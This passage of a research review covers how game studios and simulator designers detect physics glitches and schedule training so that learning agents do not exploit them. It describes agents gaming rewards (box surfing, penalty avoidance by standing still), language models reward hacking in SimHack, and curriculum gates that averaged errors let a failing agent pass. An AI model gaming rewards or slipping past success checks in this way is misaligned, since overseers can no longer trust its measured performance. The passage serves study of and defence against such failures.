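SEED's two studies used maps built for the research. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested commercial games. They first analysed 1,349 real bugs from four games, then built a system that trains agents both to win and to explore. The agents need to win because some bugs appear only late in a game, after difficult tasks that a random player would never complete. They also need to explore, because a player who always takes the winning route sees little of the rest of the game.

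Wuji combines reinforcement learning with evolution. It maintains a population of policies and favours those that balance playing well with exploring the game, so policies that lean towards either aim can survive. It found three previously unknown bugs in two popular commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

A later benchmark, *GBGallery* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of what Wuji misses. It consists of 76 bugs that developers at the Chinese company NetEase had already fixed, put back into five of the company's games. Each run of the five testing methods lasted 12 hours. Wuji found 23% of the bugs on average, and random play found 15%. One standard reinforcement-learning method found 17%, or 23% with a curiosity reward added, so most of the advantage over random play seems to come from exploration. Thirty-six of the bugs were not found by any of the five methods.

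Learning agents miss some glitches because of how they are rewarded. In a tower-defence game, one display error appeared only when a player destroyed all of their own towers. The agents earned reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them, so they avoided doing this, and only random play found the bug. Only agents that had learned to play found another bug, a crash caused by a skill that becomes available in the last 45 seconds of the game. Li and colleagues recommend combining learning agents with random play.

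The results also suggest that the number of distinct game states a method visits is a better measure of progress than the one programmers usually use, the share of code executed. That share often stopped rising within half an hour and differed little between methods, while the number of states visited varied more. In three of the five games, the number of states was also more closely related to the number of bugs found than the share of code was.

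More than half of the 76 bugs were errors in the game's rules, and none of the benchmark's five categories covers physics. The percentages are therefore at best a rough guide to how well these methods would find faults in a physics engine.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

An agent that walks through a wall gets its reward, and its observations don't show that this is a mistake. A rule or a person has to judge whether the event is a glitch, and software testers call that rule or person a test oracle. If the oracle is poor, an agent can explore the whole game and still be of little use.

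Crashes are easy to detect because a program can check whether the game is still running. But most physics faults, such as a character falling through the floor, don't crash the game.

Time limits catch characters that are stuck. SEED's researchers looked for places where unusually many episodes ended, and found every trap they had planted. The method also marked a pit that the designers had built to trap players, which was a false alarm of sorts. More seriously, time limits miss faults that help the agent, which are the ones a learner would exploit. Li and colleagues had a rule that raises an alarm when a player finishes a task faster than should be possible. That would catch many shortcuts, provided someone knows the fastest time possible without exploiting a fault.

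A boundary works well for detecting when agents escape the playable area. Gordillo and colleagues let the designer mark the edge of that area and saved the path of any agent that crossed it, unless an earlier agent had crossed at nearly the same place. The designer could also mark regions inside the map that players should not be able to enter, and one of these turned out to have a way in. But a boundary does not reveal shortcuts between places that players are allowed to reach, such as the climbable corner beside the lift. The researchers found that shortcut when they used their software to find a route between two points and noticed that the route didn't use the lift.

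Developers can also write specific rules into the game, for example that a tower's level must never be zero. These rules are precise, but somebody has to think of them first. Li and colleagues wrote theirs for bugs they already knew about, so their 23% mostly measures how often an agent reached a bug. A studio looking for unknown bugs would also have to recognise them.

Image classifiers detect glitches from the screen image instead. Gisslén and Tollmar describe a network trained on artificial glitches such as missing or stretched textures. It detected 88% of the glitches, with a false-positive rate of 8.7%. Because glitches are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. If one frame in a thousand contained a glitch, then in a million frames the classifier would catch 880 of the 1,000 glitches and raise about 87,000 false alarms. It also recognises only the kinds of glitch it was trained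 on, and it can't detect a hole in a wall if the hole isn't visible on screen.

Newer systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, tested six such models at Sony Interactive Entertainment. An exploring agent walked through a level while the program switched off the collision surfaces of random objects, so the character sometimes sank into them. The models then had to pick out the frames in which two solid objects overlapped.

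The best of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Flash, caught 82% of the faulty frames. It classified 85% of frames correctly when the normal ones showed a character standing in the open, but 61% when they showed a character close to walls or partly hidden. Guessing would give 50%. All six models had this difficulty. They seem to mistake closeness for overlap, and many of these frames are hard for people too, because a single image gives little information about depth. Celemin and colleagues recommend the models only as a first filter before human review or another check.

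In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, inspect 19,738 frames selected from 41 hours of video. The video came from automated runs during ordinary testing at Electronic Arts. The model flagged 2,002 frames, and about half of those showed real bugs. Having a second model check the first one's answers raised that share only slightly, to 55% at best.

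In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47% were on-screen error messages and only 3% concerned physics or collisions. The study doesn't report what share of all bugs the model caught, so it's unclear whether physics faults were rare in the footage or the model missed them.

That leaves people, who know what the designers intended and can tell a broken wall from a secret passage. But their time is the scarcest resource, and Lu and colleagues report that nobody watches most of the video from overnight runs unless there is reason to suspect a serious error.

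### Putting learning agents into a production game

Gillberg and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the AutoPlayers bots in two large productions, Battlefield 2042 and the 2023 version of Dead Space. Scripts still chose where to go, and a trained network took over only for movement that was hard to script, which was flying a helicopter in Battlefield 2042 and floating without gravity in Dead Space. In early versions of Battlefield 2042, even expert players struggled to fly the helicopters, and the flight physics kept changing.

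The game's constant changes were one of the main difficulties. A policy trained to fly a helicopter on Monday may not be able to fly it on Friday if the helicopter has changed. The team advises starting with a stable copy of the game and accepting no updates until training works, then testing the training set-up continuously, because the network will almost certainly need retraining later.

Training also needs many copies of the game, and large games run slowly. A multiplayer game can host many agents at once, so the team ran 250 on five servers for Battlefield 2042, but managed only seven for Dead Space, which is single-player. To save time, they first trained the agents in a simple imitation of the game, then on a bare test range, and finally in the real levels. The finished network had to be small because each decision had to take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

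Running the game faster than real time would have helped, but it broke the physics. When the team tried it, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training. An agent testing at that speed would report faults that no player could encounter, and developers could easily waste days on them.

The paper does not report how many bugs the agents found. It concludes that integration is possible but difficult, and that studios should use reinforcement learning only where scripts fall short. Electronic Arts has also tried a faster way to train agents. Its *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research to the Growing Demands of AAA Game Testing* describes agents that learn by imitating a developer's play, which in one case took 20 minutes instead of five hours. Adoption remains difficult, however. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which draws on experiments with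 commercial games including Battlefield 6, argues that academic research overlooks the difficulties of real productions.

### Testers built on language models

Since 2025, much of the new work has replaced the trained policy with a large language model, which can read a quest description and act on it without training in the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a system built with NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab. TITAN turns the game state into a short description and suggests about five sensible actions for the model to choose from. After 20 actions without progress, it prompts the model to review its attempts and report any suspected bug.

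On 20 tasks from two online games, TITAN found 15 bugs and Wuji found 9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wuji, which had only an hour per task to train and explore, versus 12 hours in GBGallery. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false.

TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs. One let the character pass through walls and floors into empty space because a missing file had stopped the collision data from loading. This flaw was similar to the wall SEED planted, but it occurred in a commercial game. Wuji and the professional testers in the study kept to the expected route and did not find it.

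Riot Games has relied more on ready-made parts. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) connected ordinary language models to a role-playing game. The game was unpublished, so the models could not have read about its quests during training. The researchers planted one bug in each of 48 quests. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of them. Astra also found 11 bugs that the researchers had not planted.

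Another language model judged the bug reports in this study, using the game's source code, the list of planted bugs and a full log of each session. It confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports, and the last was inconclusive. Access to the code is an advantage over judging from screenshots because the judge can check what the game was supposed to do. A studio looking for unknown bugs would have the code but not the list.

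These agents test physics less thoroughly than one might infer from their scores. Most of the planted bugs concerned quests, directions and balance. The agent also acts mainly through commands such as "go to this place", which the game carries out for it, so it doesn't push against walls or jump at odd angles the way a SEED agent does. It did get stuck between a cart and a rock, and it reported other places where characters could not move properly.

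Once an agent has completed a quest, another model turns the log into a plan that the game can run by itself. One such plan plays through the whole game in under eight minutes without calling a language model, so the studio can cheaply repeat the test on every new version. The plan checks the game's current state before each action, so it breaks less easily than a recording of button presses. Early plans still failed when they relied on the old positions of characters who had since moved.

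The tools studios use every day are more modest than the research. Scripted bots remain the standard tool at Electronic Arts, which adds learned movement where scripting is too hard. Wang and colleagues report that eight game-testing pipelines use TITAN. The vision-language models at Sony and Electronic Arts and the Riot agent were still experiments when the papers appeared, although Lu and colleagues worked with real production footage.

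### What carries over to a training simulator

A team hardening a robot simulator can use many of the same methods. Missing collision surfaces are as much a problem in a reconstructed kitchen as in a game level, and an agent with free control of its movements will find them in the same way. Boundaries and minimum completion times are easy to add. The team can also save every exploit it finds and retest it after each change to the engine.

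The oracle problem is easier for robot simulators than for games, because a simulator is supposed to match reality. A game designer may want a character to jump three metres high, so a physically impossible jump is not necessarily a fault. SimuGuard used reality as its standard when it compared an object's speed with the speed gravity could have given it. None of the game studies tried rewarding a testing agent for gaining energy from nowhere, which would make it search directly for the faults that Sims's swimmers found by accident.

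Coverage is much harder for a simulated robot arm than for a game map. SEED divided its map into about 25,000 points and needed a day to visit most of them. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ combinations, before counting the objects the arm might touch. No tester can visit them all, so the designers have to decide which ones matter.

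The biggest difference is that a studio needs to fix only the faults that players will find and object to. Hardly any players will ever see a glitch that requires a perfectly timed input on 40 consecutive frames, and the studio can release a correction if someone does. A learning agent can produce such a sequence, and if the sequence earns reward, training will make it more common. A simulator's designers therefore have to worry about much rarer faults, including those that only an agent more capable than their tester would find.

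Studios can also repair one place at a time. When the physics engine threw SEED's agent into the sky, the researchers closed the gap between the two objects and left the engine unchanged. This repair makes sense for a map that every player shares, but it achieves very little in a simulator that generates thousands of scenes automatically, because another gap of the same width will soon appear.

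## The case for leaving flaws in place and scheduling the training

Designers who can't fix every flaw by hand can leave the flaws in place and rely on a training schedule instead. Few researchers have argued for this as a general policy, and the best arguments for it come from work that mostly had other aims. No engine is exact, so some flaws will survive any repair. Accurate physics is slow to simulate and can make a skill harder to learn. Most importantly, training reinforces only what an agent tries, and an agent that is already competent at the task may never try the exploit.

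### No engine is exact

The laws of rigid contact don't always have a solution. A rod sliding over rough ground can reach positions in which no set of forces satisfies those laws, and others in which several sets do. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, gives this example and points out that simulators have the same problem.

Engines make different trade-offs. In PhysX and Bullet, another common engine, surfaces push only when they touch, but the simplified friction is stronger in some directions than others. MuJoCo models friction more accurately, but its method causes the small gap that opens when an object slips. Abuelsamen quotes an earlier comparison of contact solvers, which concluded that every existing method gives up some accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

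Accuracy also takes computing time, especially for hands, because a grasp consists of many lasting contacts on a light object. In one test that Abuelsamen describes, MuJoCo's developers simulated a hand holding a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept its grip. Across four engines, that step ranged from milliseconds, in MuJoCo, to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500. The developers were testing their own product on simple shapes, so the ranking may favor MuJoCo. Even so, an engine that needs 20-microsecond steps must compute 50,000 of them per simulated second.

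Some designers therefore increase the simulator's accuracy only as training progresses. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) models soil as particles, and the simulation slows as their number grows. The agent starts with obstacles lying on the surface, which need only a few particles, so its least skilled practice takes place in the fastest simulation. Once it reaches a target success rate, it moves on to partly buried obstacles and then to deeply buried ones, with more particles at each stage.

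### When accuracy makes a skill harder to learn

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that pursuing fidelity can itself hinder learning. The position paper comes from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, and its main example is Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo.

A humanoid's policy usually chooses a target angle for each joint and leaves the force to a simple controller. Apart from a damping term, the controller applies

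torque = K · (target angle − actual angle)

An untrained agent explores by choosing targets at random. In a light robot, K can be small, so random targets make the legs stutter, which turns into quick little steps, and the robot soon learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs a larger K to hold itself up against gravity. Random targets then require more torque than the motors can supply, so the motors often run at their limits, where many different targets produce the same torque and the agent learns little from trying them.

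The problem grows with the size of the robot. K has to increase in proportion to mass times height. If every dimension grows by a factor of c, mass grows by c³, so K has to grow by c⁴. Motor torque grows only with the motor's volume, or c³. A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the K but gets only 8 times the torque. Its engineers can either set a realistic K and accept slow learning, or set a low K and get a policy that fails on the real robot.

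Morgenstein and colleagues avoid the choice by using two simulators. The first, built with NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, is deliberately unrealistic. K is low, and the joints have no friction, no delay and no limits on torque or speed. While one network learns to walk there, another learns to predict the robot's next joint angles, body positions and foot contacts. The team then trains a new policy in a MuJoCo model carefully matched to the hardware, rewarding it for following the predicted movements without passing it any motor commands from the first simulator. The new policy then ran on the real Apollo without further training.

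This arrangement still uses accurate physics, but later in training. It might also filter out some exploits. If the first policy had learned to move with the help of a force that exists only in the loose simulator, the second would have to produce the same movement without that force. But the paper doesn't test this, and it reports neither success rates nor a comparison with a policy trained directly in the accurate model. The Apollo result shows that the method can work on one robot, but not whether it works better than ordinary training.

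### What a competent agent never tries

The boldest argument for scheduling is that a competent agent won't stumble on the exploit. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the fullest statement of the reasoning, although it discusses AI systems in general, not simulators. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the common assumption that a trained agent wants reward. Under policy-gradient methods, reward only makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did before the reward arrived. An agent rewarded for putting away trash gets better at putting away trash, but it need not develop any interest in the reward.

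This is consistent with the textbook theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward, because those theorems apply only to a learner that covers every situation. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every possible situation and repeatedly passes each value back to the situations that lead to it, so a huge reward on the far side of the world eventually changes what the agent does at home. Turner remarks that if the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take drugs. No real agent covers every situation, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

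Turner then imagines a button that delivers reward directly. An agent that happened to press it early in training would become more likely to press it again. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. By then the agent cares about trash and can work out that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash.

Put a physics flaw in place of the button, and this becomes an argument for a training schedule. Two features of policy-gradient training support it. One is that exploration consists mostly of small random variations on actions the policy already favours, and these variations usually shrink as the agent improves. The other is that most modern versions compare the reward R of an episode with the reward b that the agent normally earns:

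Δθ ∝ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose that walking earns 10 points, a clumsy first attempt at jittering across the floor earns 3, and expert jittering earns 20. A beginner normally earns nothing, so the clumsy attempt scores 3 points more than usual. Training reinforces it, and with practice the agent reaches 20. If the agent can already walk well, the same attempt scores 7 points less than usual, so training makes it less likely. Expert jittering would still earn more than walking, but the walker has no gradual path to it.

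This protection works only against exploits that take practice. In RoboTwin, a can flew out of its basket after an ordinary release. If a task rewarded throwing, one such accident would earn the full reward, making it attractive to an agent at any skill level.

The analogy with the button is also imperfect. Turner's trash collector ends up refusing to press it because it can foresee how that would affect its training. A walking policy can't foresee this, so it avoids the exploit only because it hasn't tried it yet.

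One commenter on the essay objected that limited exploration leads an agent to learn the task, rather than some other source of reward, only if reward and task agree perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Another replied that the two may agree well enough in the early examples, and that the agent might then come to pursue the task, the reward or both, with no easy way to predict which. The objection is even more serious for flawed simulators, because reward and task stop agreeing as soon as the agent triggers a flaw during ordinary practice. A schedule can therefore protect the agent only from flaws that it is unlikely to trigger while learning the task.

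Turner also limited the essay's scope in a later note, restricting it to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. Some other algorithms learn to predict the value of each action, and they can overestimate actions they have hardly tried and then select them for that reason. Turner was also writing about agents that would choose reward over finishing the task. A robot can exploit a contact error without having reward as its goal, because training has reinforced a movement that worked. The essay explains how an exploit could go undiscovered, but gives no reason to expect this to happen often.

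### What a schedule can change

Designers can change the task, the starting state, the reward or the physics from one stage of training to the next. The schedules described here were meant to make learning faster or more reliable, so the claim that they also protect against physics flaws is inferred from how they work.

Changing the task is the most familiar approach. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a controller to swing a pendulum upright and balance it while the board beneath it tilts by up to 15 degrees. An untrained policy hardly ever gets the pendulum upright on the full task and has almost nothing to learn from, so training starts with a pendulum that swings along a single axis. Once the policy succeeds about 91.5% of the time, the team adds the second axis on a stationary board, then moves the board faster and faster. In *Catch It All!*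 (2026), a robot hand learns to catch thrown objects overhand. At first, every object flies to the same point, 10 centimetres above and 10 centimetres behind the hand.

Starting with easy tasks could keep an agent away from flaws that depend on speed or force. If Karl Sims had first rewarded his swimmers for moving slowly to a target, rapid twitching would have earned them little, and they might have developed proper strokes. But starting with easy tasks can also backfire. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems and found that an easy-to-hard order made reward hacking worse.

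A schedule of starting states decides where each episode begins. DemoStart, one of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey, rewards the agent only for finishing the task. It starts episodes from states taken from demonstrations so that the agent succeeds often enough to learn. An agent that begins with its gripper on a drawer handle spends its early episodes pulling and has little opportunity to reach badly modelled parts of the scene. SEED's game testers instead started agents in rarely visited places to expose more faults.

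Reward schedules usually begin with the main goal and add penalties later. RotateIt, a method for turning objects in a robot's fingers, starts with no penalty on unwanted rotation and gradually raises that penalty's weight to 0.1. With the full penalty from the start, the policy learned only to hold the object still. *Catch It All!* multiplies its penalties on arm and hand movements by 20 over training, and also schedules the throws and motor torque. To keep an agent away from a physics flaw, a designer would probably do the reverse, penalising violent motion or rewarding a normal gait early in training and relaxing those terms later.

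Changing the physics is the only approach that can temporarily switch off a flaw. ManipTrans, which trains robot hands to copy human movements, starts with no gravity and high friction. It restores both to normal while narrowing the permitted fingertip error from 6 to 4 centimetres. DexMachina attaches virtual springs to the object, which carry out the task at first and then weaken until the hand must do it alone. An agent could likewise learn to grip a can while contact is soft and violent ejections are rare, then train with stiffer contact later.

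But soft contact has its own flaws, and an agent may learn to depend on them. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found a similar dependence when agents first learned with exact object positions from the simulator and then had to work from camera images. The early stage sped up later learning on some tasks but held the agent back on others because the policy had come to rely on precision that the cameras couldn't supply. These results show that early learning persists, as the argument for scheduling requires, but also that it can include bad habits.

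Physics schedules also don't reliably help with their original purpose. DexMachina rebuilt ManipTrans's schedule in its own set-up and found that it did no better than training without one. The benefit may depend on details of the task or the engine that nobody has identified.

### QuasiSim

*Parameterized Quasi-Physical Simulators for Dexterous Manipulations Transfer* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents the most elaborate physics schedule. Its system, QuasiSim, takes a recording of a person handling an object and searches for motor commands that make a robot hand do the same. This search is difficult in an accurate simulator because a finger that stops a millimetre short of a cup exerts no force on it, while one that goes a millimetre further may knock it over. Small changes to the commands therefore have either no effect or a drastic one, and neither result indicates how to improve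 the commands.

QuasiSim softens two things. It treats the hand as a cloud of points, each moving according to

m·ẍ = J·u + α·(f + a)

Here m is the mass of the point and ẍ is its acceleration. The joint forces u act on the point through J, f is the outside forces, and a is an extra force the program may apply to that point alone. When α is 0.1, the program can nudge a fingertip into place without moving the whole finger, as if the hand were made of rubber. Setting α to 0 removes the extra forces and makes the hand rigid again.

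Contact is the other thing that starts soft. The main part of the contact force is a spring:

force = k · (D − s) when s < D

where s is the distance from the point to the object's surface, k the stiffness and D the distance at which contact begins. With a large D and a small k, the finger starts to push gently before it arrives, and the push grows smoothly as it gets closer. The search can then tell that moving closer helps. As D shrinks and k grows, the force becomes more like that of a real collision.

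Training has three stages. In the first, α falls from 0.1 to 0 while contact stays as soft as possible. In the second, contact stiffens in eight steps, and at each step the program improves the commands from the previous step. In the third, neural networks learn to correct the remaining differences between QuasiSim and an established engine, either Bullet or Isaac Gym, while the program keeps improving the commands.

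Liu and colleagues tested the system on 51 recordings, including some of tool use and some involving both hands. The strictest of three standards allowed errors of up to 10 degrees and 10 centimetres. The team also applied the schedule to a reinforcement-learning method called DGrasp-Tracking. The results in Bullet were as follows.

| Method | Success, strictest standard | Success, middle standard | Success, loosest standard |
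|---|---|---|---|
| QuasiSim, full schedule | 27% | 37% | 59% |
| QuasiSim, some stages removed | 12% | 27% | 51% |
| QuasiSim, stiff contact from the start | 0% | 18% | 29% |
| DGrasp-Tracking, with schedule | 8% | 24% | 37% |
| DGrasp-Tracking, without schedule | 0% | 16% | 16% |

The schedule roughly doubled success for both methods by the loosest standard. On a real robot hand, QuasiSim completed 8 of 12 movements without dropping the object, compared with 4 for DGrasp-Tracking. The movements tested had already gone well in simulation, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

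These results strongly support the claim that the schedule makes optimization easier, which was the aim. They provide little evidence about avoiding exploits, because Liu and colleagues didn't look for any. The early stages give the hand something very like an exploit, an extra force on each point that no motor could supply. The schedule later removes this force, so the search has to find a solution without it. But the schedule doesn't remove flaws in the final engine. The last stage trains QuasiSim to imitate Bullet or Isaac Gym, so QuasiSim may well reproduce their errors. The main method searches for a sequence of commands by following gradients through the simulator, so the reasoning about what a policy samples applies more directly to DGrasp-Tracking.

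### Teaching the task before adding penalties

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, dealt with exploits more directly, but in the reward rather than the physics. Engineers often want a robot to complete a task and also to move smoothly or save energy, so they add the terms together:

r = r_task + w · r_extra

In most of the experiments, the extra term penalised large motor commands. An agent can avoid that penalty entirely by standing still, and some agents trained on the full reward learned to stand still or barely move.

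The team's remedy trains the agent in two phases, first on r_task alone and then on the full reward. The switch depends on the critic, a network that predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring. It happens once the critic's predictions for the policy's own actions have stayed high enough for 20,000 steps in a row. The program stores both rewards for every action, so it can reuse experience from the first phase after the switch.

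Freitag and colleagues compared this schedule with training on the full reward from the start, using two standard algorithms and 15 simulated control tasks. They trained for two million steps per run and used four random seeds. The schedule did as well or better in almost every case. It helped most where the penalty conflicted with the task, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Agents trained on the full reward from the start never learned to run and collected most of their reward by keeping their motor commands small. The schedule made little difference to balancing a pole on a cart, because that task requires only small commands. It also didn't help with tasks that the agent couldn't learn even without the penalty.

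In a harder test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles while holding a set speed, following a planned path and moving smoothly. With both algorithms, the robot reached the goal more often when the schedule was used. The better algorithm, a version of soft actor-critic, kept a high success rate even when the extra terms for speed, path and smoothness had their full weight.

The published version of the paper (2025) includes the experiment most relevant to the argument about competence. When, at the switch, the team erased what the network had learned but kept the stored experience, performance dropped substantially. When they erased the experience and kept the network, performance hardly dropped on the control tasks, though it did for the wheeled robot. So the skill learned in the first phase, rather than the stored experience, kept the agent from settling for the penalty-free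 option, at least in the simpler tasks. Switching suddenly or gradually made little difference.

The schedule also had weaknesses. Freitag and colleagues report that a policy that succeeded in the first phase sometimes got worse in the second. The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold for switching phases. For one difficult task, turning an object with a robot finger, only two of four runs reached the second phase at the highest penalty weight. The team cites an earlier study of automated trucks that found a three-stage reward schedule largely ineffective.

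A more basic difference from physics exploits is that standing still earned less total reward than doing the task efficiently, as the scheduled agents' higher scores show. The schedule helped the agent reach a behaviour with higher reward that it would otherwise have missed. Many physics exploits earn more reward than the intended behaviour, since a creature with free energy can outswim one that obeys the laws of motion. Once an agent finds such an exploit, further training favours it. Being competent at the task might stop the agent from finding the exploit, but these experiments don't show that.

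### Gates, and how an unskilled agent passes them

A schedule that depends on the agent's competence needs a way to measure it, and many use a success rate. In *Closed-Loop Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Microfiber Shape Control* (2026), two tiny grippers bend a fibre into a given shape, and the permitted error shrinks from 1.2 to 0.01 millimetres over 13 levels. The agent moves up a level when it succeeds in more than 70% of its last 50 episodes, and down a level when it succeeds in fewer than 30%.

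Fifty episodes is a small sample. A policy with a true success rate of 60% will exceed 70% in about one such sample in twenty, and because the program keeps checking, the policy will probably move up before long. The pendulum study used 300 episodes for each condition. With that sample size, the same policy would exceed 70% less than once in a thousand tries.

A larger sample doesn't help if the gate between stages measures only the success rate, because exploits count as successes. An agent that finds a flaw in the first stage will move to the second with the exploit already learned. To prevent this, the designer needs a test oracle that can tell exploits from legitimate successes, the same kind that game studios need to recognise glitches.

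Gates can also promote an agent that has learned nothing useful. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents this in a simulated humanoid trained in four stages. The evidence comes from one robot and one random seed, with no tests on a real machine. But one of the failures it reports follows from simple arithmetic and could occur in any schedule with the same kind of gate.

The robot had to lift one leg by following a reference motion, a prescribed sequence of joint angles. At each check, the gate averaged the error between the robot's joint angles and the reference over all joints and the whole motion. If the average was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), the schedule increased the height of the lift.

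Suppose the gate tracks N joints over T time steps. One joint misses its target by an angle E during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The large miss adds at most ρ·T·E to the total error. The other errors add at most N·T·ε, because there are at most N·T of them. Dividing by N·T gives the average:

average error ≤ ρ·E/N + ε

The policy is certain to pass a gate with threshold τ whenever the right-hand side is below τ, which means whenever

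E < N·(τ − ε)/ρ

With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians, a miss lasting 30% of the motion and other errors of up to 0.05 radians, the gate would accept a miss of up to about 6.7 radians in one joint, which is more than a full turn. No hip can miss by that much, so any possible hip failure would pass, even though the hip is the joint that matters most. Bora calls this dilution, and it gets worse as a robot gains more joints.

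In the actual run, the robot kept both feet on the ground. Its hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If the miss lasted about 30% of the motion, as Bora estimates, it added roughly 0.03 radians to the average, an eighth of the threshold. The schedule therefore raised the target height seven times, as fast as its settings allowed. An additional rule against falling didn't help, because the robot didn't fall while standing on both feet.

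Bora proposes a gate that uses the largest error among the joints the motion moves and also checks the outcome directly. For a leg lift, the raised foot must reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing. The force condition matters because an earlier measure of foot height falsely showed 61 to 69% of the target during training. The random variation used for exploration had been tipping the foot onto its toe while it still carried much of the robot's weight. When Bora removed that variation, the policy did not lift the foot at all.

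A designer should also record how often an agent fails the gate's check. If every check ends in promotion, the checks provide no evidence of whether the agent is competent, and promoting it at fixed times might work just as well.

The opposite mistake is a gate that no agent can pass. At one point Bora required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half height it was in the air for only about 30%. Playing the reference through the simulator once before training would have revealed this. It would also have revealed a worse problem with the original leg lift, which placed the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot. The robot could not have followed that motion without falling, but the gate promoted it anyway, which hid the fact that the task was impossible. Seven changes to the rewards, starting conditions and exploration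 had failed to produce a real lift.

Even a sound gate can lose its effect when training stops and resumes. Engineers usually save the network's weights but leave the schedule's current level in the simulator's settings. When Bora resumed training for a new stage, the target walking speed fell from 1.7 metres per second back to 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 iterations, and terrain difficulty dropped as well. Bora recommends saving the level with the network, since an agent that returns to easy tasks gets no practice at the hard ones and may lose the skill meant to keep it away from the flaw.

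## Does repair ever finish?

A team that could remove every flaw worth exploiting would have little reason to schedule its training around them. The best-known evidence on whether repair ever ends comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which agents kept finding flaws after the designers thought they had seen everything the game could produce.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI built the game on the MuJoCo engine (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders play one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team can't move it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers stay frozen for the first 96. After that, the hiders earn a point at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker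 can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps. Both teams learned by playing each other, so each had to adapt whenever the other improved.

In the earliest version, the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards forever. But OpenAI's own list of surprises, as Packt Hub reported it, describes the hiders running off with a box, and only in rare cases. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty of 10 points for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square, and the hiders stopped running away.

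The agents then went through a series of strategies. The episode counts come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Total episodes | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| about 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| about 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| about 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
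| about 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before they build |

The researchers expected no new strategies after the ramps were locked, but the seekers learned to drag a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The team called this box surfing.

Box surfing worked because the designers had programmed agents to move by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. A person standing on a crate can't drive it across the floor this way, because any forward push on the crate pushes the person back equally hard. In the arena, the force on an agent came with no opposite force on anything else. A seeker that grabbed the box under its feet was attached to it, so the force moved them both. MuJoCo computed all of this correctly, but the designers had left the opposite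 force out of the world they built on it.

That flaw was there from the first episode, but the seekers had little use for it while they could still move the ramps. At the speed Baker and colleagues report for an earlier part of training, 380 million episodes would take about four days. A team that stopped after three days would have concluded that its arena had no such problem. Less varied training could also hide the flaw. When the researchers removed the walls, the agents never got beyond the fourth strategy (counting the initial running and chasing as the first), and in the simplest arenas they stopped at the second.

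The researchers left the movement rule alone, and the hiders countered surfing by locking every box in advance. This defence was only partial, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had found surfing surprising and exciting. They were studying how competition produces new strategies, so they had less reason to remove it than a robotics team would.

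Two other tricks exploited the contact physics. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards, according to an OpenAI post quoted by The Sociable. The launch sounds like the violent separation of overlapping bodies that threw a can out of RoboTwin's basket, but the post gives no cause. The paper's main text gives no episode count for either trick, or for the running away, and mentions no repair to the contact physics. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside, which would have discouraged them from removing a ramp.

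### Three penalties and the same trick

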